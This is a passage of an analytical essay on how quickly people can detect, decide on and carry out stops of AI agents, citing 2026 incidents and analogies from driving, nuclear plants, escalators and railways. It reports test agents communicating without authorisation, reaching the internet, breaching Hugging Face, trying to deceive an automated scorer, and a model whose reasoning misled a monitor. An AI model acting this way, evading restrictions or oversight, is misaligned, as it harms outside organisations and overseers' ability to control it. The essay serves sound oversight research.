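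The signs in May left far more time to respond. Agents first reached the internet through the software store 45 days before the breach, so even a six-week response would have come before the harm. It might also have changed the model, because OpenAI says that the agents behind the July events trained while the message board and internet access were available. Its later review of one contributing training run found that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. In some cases, training had rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. Someone who understood the May signs could have paused the training, removed those rewards and closed the board before the model learned to rely on it.

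That would not have guaranteed safety. A narrow repair achieved little in early July, and if OpenAI had only blocked the first route to the internet in May, agents might well have found another by June. To prevent the intrusion, staff would have had to recognise the pattern, which was harder than spotting any one violation. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a shorter public account published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

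The May signs also look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Agents often cheat in training, usually by looking up answers on public websites, and a request for a missing file would hardly stand out among thousands of such cases. The failure to connect the sightings is much harder to excuse. By 5 July, people at OpenAI had seen unauthorised messages, unauthorised internet access and an outage caused by an agent, and someone who knew about all three might have hesitated before restarting the tests.

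Better monitoring could have caught the July activity as well. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read models' written reasoning, mainly on internal coding agents and many training runs, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If staff had then taken the same five and a half hours to act, they would have acted at least 18 hours before the breach.

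The estimate may be somewhat generous. OpenAI used hindsight about this incident to improve the monitors in its investigation, and monitors that recognise a known kind of misconduct may do worse on a new one. But there were signs for a monitor to find, because the agents were unusually open in their reasoning. Some tried to alter records of their work to deceive the automated scorer, but OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers, and the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its monitors read.

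### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company's detection system uses language models to sort security alerts, and that linking several signals exposed the attack. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which puts the last of about 17,600 recorded actions at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about 58 hours after the first breach. OpenAI's alert came nearly six days later.

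Accounts differ on how those 58 hours were split between noticing the attack and stopping it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. If so, detection took about ten hours, and most of the delay came afterwards. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security tools produced signals but nothing raised the alert level as it should have, so the signals were not connected during the attack.

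Both accounts could be right if a tool flagged something on Saturday and a person understood it on Monday, since either event could count as "detecting" the intrusion. A company that reports its average time to detect an intrusion should say which event it measures, because in this case the two may have been two days apart.

The agents did much of their work in that gap. According to Noze's daily figures, they took 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July, 44% of the total. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. An overseer who first looked at the alerts on Monday morning would have missed the most useful time to intervene.

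OpenAI's three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also fell on weekends. Three alerts are too few to prove anything about staffing, but agents keep working on weekends, when many of the people who understand them are off.

Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards against misuse blocked material that looked like a cyberattack. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own machines.

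For several days, each company had evidence that the other needed. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a worried customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

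The agents' motive took longer still to establish. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of outside investigators who spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to Forlini, they found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that the agents spent most of their effort learning how the automated scorer worked so that they could make those answers look honestly earned. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

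Hugging Face did not need to know any of this to cut off the agents. To stop harmful conduct, an overseer only has to recognise that it is harmful or forbidden. The motive matters more for correcting the model, since training an agent not to steal answers may do little to reduce its tendency to try to fool the scorer. The overseer can investigate the motive after stopping the conduct, because correcting the model is much less urgent.

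### Anthropic's unread transcripts

Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, found three incidents the next day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so it went unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days, although Anthropic found it within a day of starting the review.

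Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so any connection to a real outside system was a fairly plain sign that something had gone wrong. The transcripts recorded the models' actions, but nobody was monitoring them in real time, and Anthropic concedes that it and its testing partner, Irregular, could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

A forbidden connection is easier to recognise than misuse of a permitted one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in the AISI exercise had allowed internet access on purpose. An alarm for any connection would therefore not have helped an overseer notice misuse. A person or another AI system would have had to judge what the model was doing with its access.

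The runs in Anthropic's cases involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would often have left time for a person to step in. But two one-minute checks on each of 141,006 runs would take about 4,700 hours, so people would need software to choose which runs to read. Some of the harm also happened too quickly for occasional checks. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it in that time. The package repository's security systems removed it automatically, long before Anthropic knew it existed.

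The victims did not reliably detect the activity either. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, the two it could reach at first had not noticed it. Hugging Face had security staff and AI tools to spot an intrusion, but a smaller company may have neither. If a developer relies on victims to report what its agents do, the least protected victims will tend to find out last.

The review itself initially missed the January intrusion. Anthropic had used AI agents to search for relevant transcripts, partly because there were so many and partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The intrusion was discovered only because staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR. The model had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. An attempt to abort is about as clear a sign of trouble as an overseer could get, but this one went unexamined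 for at least six months.

Raftari concludes that an audit's coverage limits its credibility. A developer that reports finding nothing should also show that it searched every relevant record and that its method could have recognised the misconduct.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the incidents. In July, it thought they were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were simulated. It now regrets relying so heavily on those statements.

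An AI monitor can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents Anthropic examined in depth, but they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that also checked the model's actions against independent evidence, such as whether a website is real, would be harder to mislead.

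### When the model stops by itself

Google's case raises the possibility of a model noticing its own mistake. Raftari, drawing on press reports and company statements, describes tests in May 2026 in which Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations. The fictional test environment had an unintended internet connection, and Google said that Gemini mistook the websites for part of its test. Google also said that Gemini stopped in all three instances.

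A model that stops by itself can save an overseer a great deal of time, and here stopping may have limited the damage. But the model stopped only after it had gained unauthorised access, and its stopping did not make the incident known quickly. Irregular, which also ran Google's tests, described a notification in late July, and the public learned of the incident only in September. Google reportedly saw no need to disclose it publicly earlier because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage.

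Three stops also may not show how Gemini usually behaves. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets, broke into a company's system, realised the system was real and stopped. But when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. Google has published no comparable experiment, so it is hard to say whether Gemini would stop again.

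Noticing sooner might also have helped because Anthropic and Google shared a testing partner, Irregular. It built the tests in all four Anthropic cases, the first in January, and ran Google's in May. If somebody had recognised the January case at the time, a warning could have prompted checks on the later tests. This is only a possibility, because Raftari cautions that the public evidence does not show that Google's incident had the same technical cause as Anthropic's. Still, an early discovery can protect organisations that have not yet had an incident, if the company that makes the discovery tells them.

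### Tests without the usual safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both point out that these models ran without the safeguards the companies put on released products. Developers remove some safeguards in cybersecurity tests to learn what a model can do when nothing blocks it. OpenAI estimates that its standard ChatGPT set-up can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. It also found that an automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the test runs it examined. Anthropic believes its standard cyber safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

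This is a strong reason not to infer that ordinary customers' agents will soon behave the same way. The comparison is less reassuring about the developers' own tests, which run new and more capable models before anyone knows what they can do. Even a hundredfold reduction may leave too many agents when they share what they learn. If it had applied directly to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have remained, and it took only one to find a set of working Hugging Face credentials and post them for the others.

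The need to measure a model's full ability also doesn't explain the developers' lack of monitoring. A filter that blocks cyberattacks would distort the result of a cyberattack test, but a monitor that silently reads the transcript and alerts a person would not, at least until the person intervened.

### What the companies changed

Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. According to Raftari, Google's public statements are about the model stopping and the three organisations being notified. Raftari found no public technical report from the company.

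Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and then tightened the conditions for running them. According to Raftari's summary, it now checks test environments before use, states which systems a model may attack, and continuously monitors reasoning, actions and network traffic. It has also added live monitors that can alert people, block an action or end a task. METR is independently investigating the four incidents and has access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

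OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have access to tools in training or testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that unresolved problems will pause the work automatically, but according to OpenAI's own account, staff still have to pause it while the company develops an automatic system.

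On these targets, up to an hour could pass between a monitor's flag and a pause. If a monitor had flagged the first breach of Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, the hour would have ended at 05:38. By then, agents had shared some of Hugging Face's credentials with one another, but they did not run their first command on its servers until 16:07. A pause at 05:38 would therefore have come too late to prevent the first leak, but in time to prevent most of what followed. Any time the monitor took to flag the breach would add to that hour.

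The company is also drawing up rules on which warning signs staff must escalate, which teams must be told, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. These rules address a problem from early July, when the people restarting the tests did not know what their colleagues had seen. The 30-minute rule is more relevant to 27 June, when staff investigated a genuine alert and correctly traced its source. Under that rule, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was false, rather than needing a reason to stop it.

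## Deciding whether to step in

According to Raftari, OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 was for port scanning, in which a program probes other computers for ways in. The on-call staff traced it to a test but still had to judge whether the test was doing harm, and they let it continue. A response can fail at this stage even when somebody notices the problem in time.

### What a decision requires

A person who receives an alarm needs evidence of what is happening, time to judge it, and the authority to act. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping a system is an institutional practice as well as a technical one. An organisation has to decide who may stop what, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. The person who best understands an alert often lacks the authority to act on it. For example, an engineer on night duty may recognise that an agent is using a stolen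 password but have to wake a manager before cutting off a customer's system.

Nuclear safety analysts count that wait as part of the decision. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), warn against assuming that people decide instantly. The time required includes reading the indicators, gathering information, talking to colleagues and getting permission. Analysts then compare it with the time available:

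time margin = time available − time required

A negative margin means the time available is inadequate, and a margin of zero means it is barely adequate. Analysts treat a small positive margin as normal and call the time "expansive" if the margin is longer than the time required.

Suppose an AI company's staff need eight minutes to read an agent's log, seven to discuss it and five to reach a manager. If they have 15 minutes to step in, they will decide five minutes too late. If the company lets the on-call engineer decide without the manager, the decision comes just in time, even though reading and discussing the log take as long as before.

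### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have measured in great detail how drivers take over from automated cars, which is one kind of human intervention. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. They measured the time from the take-over request, or from the start of the hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

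The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and many of them probably saw no need to hurry.

The conditions made a large difference:

| Condition | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| A long time limit instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
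| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| An alert by sound or vibration instead of a visual one alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice is better supported, and people who had taken over once before were about a second faster.

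Drivers also took longer to step in when their cars monitored the road for them, averaging 2.80 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds for drivers who were supposed to keep watching it themselves. Automation that relieves people of monitoring can therefore make them slower to step in when it fails.

A driver who takes over quickly from an automated car may not take over well. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report that drivers with very little time respond fast but tend to overreact. With more time, they control the car more steadily and have fewer accidents, but if the request to take over comes too early, they may think it is a false alarm and ignore it.

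Averages also hide the slowest people, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages in the meta-analysis, and that collisions are outliers. Only five of its 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs that four manufacturers reported, but those drivers may have expected to intervene.

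Control-room task times have a similar spread. *InSight-R* (2025), a method for finding likely operator errors, follows nuclear guidance in modeling task times as lognormal, meaning that most people finish fairly quickly and a few take far longer. If a team's median decision takes ten minutes and one in twenty takes more than half an hour, the average is about 12.5 minutes, but the team would miss a 20-minute deadline about 15% of the time.

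The driving studies are useful for showing how distraction, practice and time pressure affect a response, but their figures are not a good estimate of how fast someone could stop an AI agent. A driver can see the road and already has a steering wheel, whereas an overseer may have to work out from a log what the agent has been doing.

### What extra minutes are worth

Nuclear analysts have tried to estimate how much more reliable people become when they have longer to think. In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) recommend a model from a handbook by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann that gives the chance that a whole control-room crew will fail to diagnose an abnormal event, depending on the time since its first compelling sign.

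The handbook's central estimates are a 10% chance of failure after 10 minutes, 1% after 20, 0.1% after 30 and 0.01% after an hour. The chance falls tenfold between 10 and 20 minutes and again between 20 and 30, but the next tenfold drop takes another half-hour.

On these figures, a crew is more likely to diagnose a problem correctly if it notices sooner, because it has more time to decide, and less likely to if it rushes the decision. Suppose the crew has 30 minutes before the damage becomes permanent. If it notices the problem after 20 minutes, it has ten left and a 10% chance of getting the diagnosis wrong. If it notices after ten minutes, it has 20 left and a 1% chance.

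The precise numbers deserve little confidence. Bell and Swain acknowledge that there was little information about errors of interpretation, and that the handbook's uncertainty ranges are based on judgement. The NRC has since acknowledged that many conventional methods of this kind lack strong supporting data and can have large uncertainties.

The model also describes trained crews responding to an obvious sign. People overseeing an AI agent may have only an ambiguous sign, and a misaligned agent could mislead them. Ten more minutes with the same misleading log may help them very little.

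### Why routine approval is weak oversight

Some AI agents ask a person's permission before running a command. In principle, this solves the timing problem, because the person decides before any harm begins. But when requests are frequent, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they think about some of its proposals. But a user who sees no danger in a plan may still reject it because they prefer a different design.

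Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Psychologists have known about this kind of decline since at least 1948, when Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a moving pointer for occasional irregular jumps and missed more of them after the first half-hour.

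The experiment probably overstates the problem for people working on something they care about, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where their own code was never at risk. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also defending a decision to replace most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting malicious instructions, but he accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe.

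Adding reviewers of the same kind would help less than one might expect. If two people each independently catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they catch about 25%. They may catch fewer if each relies on the other to look.

Many users avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic found that 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that an agent uses to control a computer. An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

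The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor actively and step in when necessary, instead of approving every step. That is plausible, but people who interrupt often will not necessarily catch misalignment. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

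Interrupting an agent also comes too late once it has done something that nobody can undo. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that business customers and developers used, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as e-mailing a customer. If agents asked for approval only before these, people would get about one request for every 125 actions and could consider each request more carefully.

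Intervention would depend on identifying the right actions. Claude itself classified the actions, judging each one separately, so it could miss a series of harmless-looking steps that together did permanent damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### How sure an overseer needs to be

An overseer can make two kinds of error: stopping something harmless or letting something harmful continue. Let *p* be the probability that the conduct is harmful, *C* the cost of stopping it wrongly, and *H* the cost of failing to stop it. On average, stopping costs (1 − *p*)*C* and continuing costs *pH*. Stopping is better when

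*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If letting a harmful action continue would do 1,000 units of harm and stopping a safe one would do 10, the overseer should stop any action with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. In a high-stakes setting where stopping does little harm, interventions can therefore be justified even if most of them turn out to be unnecessary.

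This assumes that stopping prevents all the harm. If stopping would prevent only a share *s*, the threshold becomes *C* / (*C* + *sH*). When half the harm is already done, the threshold in the example rises from 1% to 2%. When only 1% of the harm can still be prevented, the threshold is 50%. An overseer who waits for better evidence may therefore find stopping harder to justify.

The formula also needs a realistic value of *p*, and an alarm can make harm seem more likely than it is. Suppose one agent session in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it flags 90 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones. A flagged session therefore has only about a 0.9% chance of being harmful, just below the threshold.

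A short check can settle whether to step in. Suppose an engineer reads the log and finds something suspicious in 90% of harmful sessions and 10% of harmless ones. A suspicious log raises the probability that the session is harmful to about 7.5%, well above the threshold, and a clean one lowers it to 0.1%. If the engineer can do this before much harm occurs, waiting a few minutes greatly improves the decision.

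But the engineer will see about 111 false alarms for every real one. If these make the engineer read less carefully, as they might a tester who has approved dozens of harmless commands, they reduce the chance of catching the next real incident. *C* should include that loss, even if each unnecessary stop lasts only a minute.

### A missile alarm and an escalator

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm.

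Petrov thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. No missiles arrived. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for rocket exhaust.

Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so it is hard to say how close the world came to war. But a hasty response could have been the disaster, because retaliation would have killed vast numbers of people without stopping the missiles supposedly on their way. Suppose a mistaken launch would do as much harm as a real attack, and a justified one would prevent only 1% of that harm. Launching would then reduce expected harm only if the probability that the warning was real exceeded 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%.

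Petrov decided quickly, and he was right because he compared the alarm with other evidence instead of simply passing it on. An overseer faces a milder version of this problem when an AI system controls something that has no safe state. For example, shutting down a system that runs hospital ventilators could kill the patients the overseer wants to protect.

The opposite failure occurred near Boston in 2026. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville. He was caught in the steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

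Suddenly stopping an escalator can injure other riders. But if a death counts as a million units of harm and an unnecessary stop as 100, stopping is justified once the chance of a death exceeds about 0.01%. Anyone who saw a man trapped by his clothing had evidence that the risk was far higher, and waiting to learn more could only make things worse.

The riders also had the authority to press the button, since anyone may, but none of them had been given the task. Perez cites a study of public conflicts in which at least one bystander intervened in nine cases out of ten. This outcome was therefore unusual, but it shows the risk of relying on whoever is present. A company that lets every employee halt an AI agent still needs to make somebody responsible for doing so.

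### When a quicker decision is a better one

Whether an overseer should check before stopping depends mainly on how fast the harm is growing and how much an unnecessary stop would cost. Suppose a check takes *t* minutes and always gives the right answer, and that harmful conduct does *h* units of damage a minute. Checking first costs *pht* on average, while stopping first costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Checking first is therefore better only if

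*t* < (1 − *p*)*C* / (*ph*)

If there is a 5% chance of harm, the harm grows by 20 units a minute, and an unnecessary stop loses 100 units, the overseer can justify checking for up to 95 minutes before stopping the agent. If the harm grows ten times as fast, the limit is nine and a half minutes. If the overseer can instead pause the agent and resume it later, losing only two units, the limit at the original speed is less than two minutes. When a pause loses so little, it makes sense to pause first and investigate afterwards, because the harm doesn't grow during the investigation.

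A stop does little harm only if people can also reverse it promptly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It argued that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company released Fable 5 worldwide again on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method. The government has not published the order, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the danger justified the stop. But a quick decision led to more than two weeks of disruption, so *C* was much higher than it would be for a brief pause.

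Clear signals let people make much of the decision in advance. Bell and Swain write that plant operators who have properly rehearsed a rule for a particular emergency can act without hesitating at first. An AI developer could have its staff practise pausing any test in which an agent reaches the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. The rule would not help in a test like AISI's, which allowed internet access on purpose.

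Rehearsal also shows whether the people on duty know they are allowed to act. Deciding beforehand who can approve a stop saves time during an incident, with no loss of accuracy. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. In informational, economic and societal harms where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to act. For agentic systems, it was mostly the technical ability to stop them. Two language models coded the incidents, so these results are only a rough guide.

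## Making a stop take effect

After someone decides to stop a system, the stop still has to take effect, which is the last stage of the response delay. An engineer may switch off an AI agent and find that jobs it scheduled earlier are still running, or that the halt has left a customer's records half moved between databases. Perez compares AI agents with escalators, process plants and railways, whose engineers and regulators have had many decades to work out what a stop has to achieve.

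### Escalators and process plants

On an escalator, only the moving staircase has to be halted, and it is normally safe once it is still. Emergency stops are abrupt and can injure riders as a result, so operators use a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which slows the steps gradually.

A stop button only helps if somebody presses it. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. After the death at Davis station, Boston's authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, somebody used the stop within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty minutes in the first incident, in February. One case is weak evidence that the campaign worked, but the button could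 have stopped the steps almost at once on both occasions.

Operators halting a reaction in a refinery or chemical plant can cause the explosion or toxic release they are trying to prevent if they switch everything off at once. If the reaction gives off heat, for example, cutting the power may also stop the pumps that cool it. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. They might cut off the raw material first and keep the cooling on until the plant reaches a safe state, with the temperature and pressure low enough to leave it alone. Automatic systems do much of this work, and they are commonly designed so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards that state.

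Attackers can also target a shutdown system. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. A shutdown system that handles every ordinary fault may still fail if someone has tampered with it.

### Railways

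A train takes time to stop, however quickly the driver decides. If it is travelling at 40 metres per second and slows by 0.8 metres per second every second, it needs 50 seconds and one kilometre to stop. At half the speed, it needs 25 seconds and 250 metres, because stopping distance rises with the square of speed. A railway can therefore make trains stop sooner by limiting their speed beforehand.

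Stopping one train can also endanger the next one on the same track. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the following driver. The walk took about 15 minutes at a normal pace, and the train had less protection until then. A driver who heard a charge go off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. As trains became faster, the guard had to walk further, and railways eventually moved to telephones, radio and devices that set the signals to danger automatically.

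Sometimes the safest response is to keep moving for a while. On modern British trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes, because people can leave more safely at a platform. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told the passengers and the doors stayed shut, and about thirteen people climbed out onto the track.

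A halted train can also become dangerous later. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. The locomotive caught fire that night, and firefighters shut it down as the railway's instructions directed. The air brakes then lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people. The train had been stationary for hours but was never safe, because its brakes depended on an engine that the firefighters had good reason to shut down.

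### Why AI agents are harder to halt

Because ordinary software carries out an AI model's commands, whoever controls that software can close an account or cut a connection regardless of what the model writes. But an agent's work is spread over several places, and halting it in one of them may leave it running in the others. Perez lists six:

| Where to intervene | What may continue | Who usually has control |
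|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions it has already issued | Model developer |
| The agent's access to a tool | Work through other tools | Company using the agent |
| The server running the agent's program | The model, and any copy of the program elsewhere | That company or its cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | The program and requests it has already sent | Model developer |
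| The computer chips | Changes already made in other systems | Chip maker or regulator |
| The electricity supply | Changes already made in other systems | Data centre or electricity company |

Cutting the electricity may also destroy the records that investigators need. Perez adds that this list omits the software store through which the agents communicated in OpenAI's July incident. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, but the agents had a new message board three days later.

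Suppose a shop's AI agent has scheduled 500 refunds for the night, handed a stock check to a second agent, and saved a password for a supplier's website. If the owner stops only the first agent that evening, the refunds still go out, the second agent carries on, and the password still works. To stop everything, the owner has to cancel the refunds, halt the second agent, withdraw the password, and check that each step worked. If the owner has forgotten about the second agent, a faster off switch for the first won't stop it.

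Often no single company can stop an agent completely. Suppose a complete stop requires four companies to act, and each has a 90% chance of doing so within an hour. If those chances are independent, all four act in time in about 66% of cases (0.9^4). If the companies take five minutes, ten minutes, twenty minutes and three hours, part of the agent's work continues for three hours, even if the first three act faster.

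The effort to contain the Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading in 2008, was vulnerable because it relied on the voluntary cooperation of antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names. A participant later said that the group could not force anyone to do anything "because they'd quit". Perez finds no law that obliges companies sharing an AI deployment to cooperate in stopping it.

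An agent's safe state also depends on what it is doing. If it is moving records between two databases, halting it after it deletes the old copy but before it saves the new one could lose a record. It would be better to let it finish the current record and then stop. But if the agent is sending those records to a stranger, it should stop immediately. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing it to a controlled stop first. Overseers of agents need both options, and they need to know before an emergency which one applies.

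An agent can also be too willing to stop. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to the owner's and told an agent to shut down, wipe its files and give up its administrator privileges, and the agent obeyed. A stop command therefore needs a check on who is giving it. Perez argues that this check should work independently of the agent, so that the agent neither decides whether the command is valid nor controls the mechanism that enforces it. The check slightly delays the response, but without it an attacker could use the stop mechanism to do harm.

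### How often anyone stopped harmful AI

Perez's incident study gives some idea of how often people manage to stop AI systems that are doing harm. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop categories, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classify the other 1,400 separately. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

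In 972 of these cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. The 80% therefore includes both a fatal Tesla crash that was over in moments and a criminal risk-scoring program that courts used for years, so we can infer little from it about how quickly anyone could have responded.

Of the 241 stops, companies or other private institutions made 76, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system, which is closest to what people usually mean by a kill switch.

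Where nobody stopped the system, Perez asked whether anyone could have. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing, either the authority to require it or the technical means to carry it out:

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
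| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Technical means were missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that acted with little supervision. Of those 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents, which is too few to support much of a conclusion about the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing in 2026.

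The large share of missing authority depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez treated harm from AI-generated content on online platforms, such as deepfakes, as a lack of authority, because he thought the main thing missing was a legal duty to remove the content. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases of missing authority. Without those 331 cases, authority was missing in 175 of the remaining 301, or 58%. If we counted the 331 as technical failures instead, on the grounds that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance, the share would fall to 28% of all 632 cases. The contrast between physical harms and the rest is therefore more informative than the overall share, though this rule contributes to the contrast too.

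The classifications are also uncertain. The two models' answers matched in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled the differences using his own judgement and rules he had mostly fixed in advance. He also checked 24 of the harder cases where the answers matched, and changed five. The database contains only reported incidents. If an engineer quietly stops an agent before it does damage, the case is unlikely to appear, so the true rate of successful stops may be higher.

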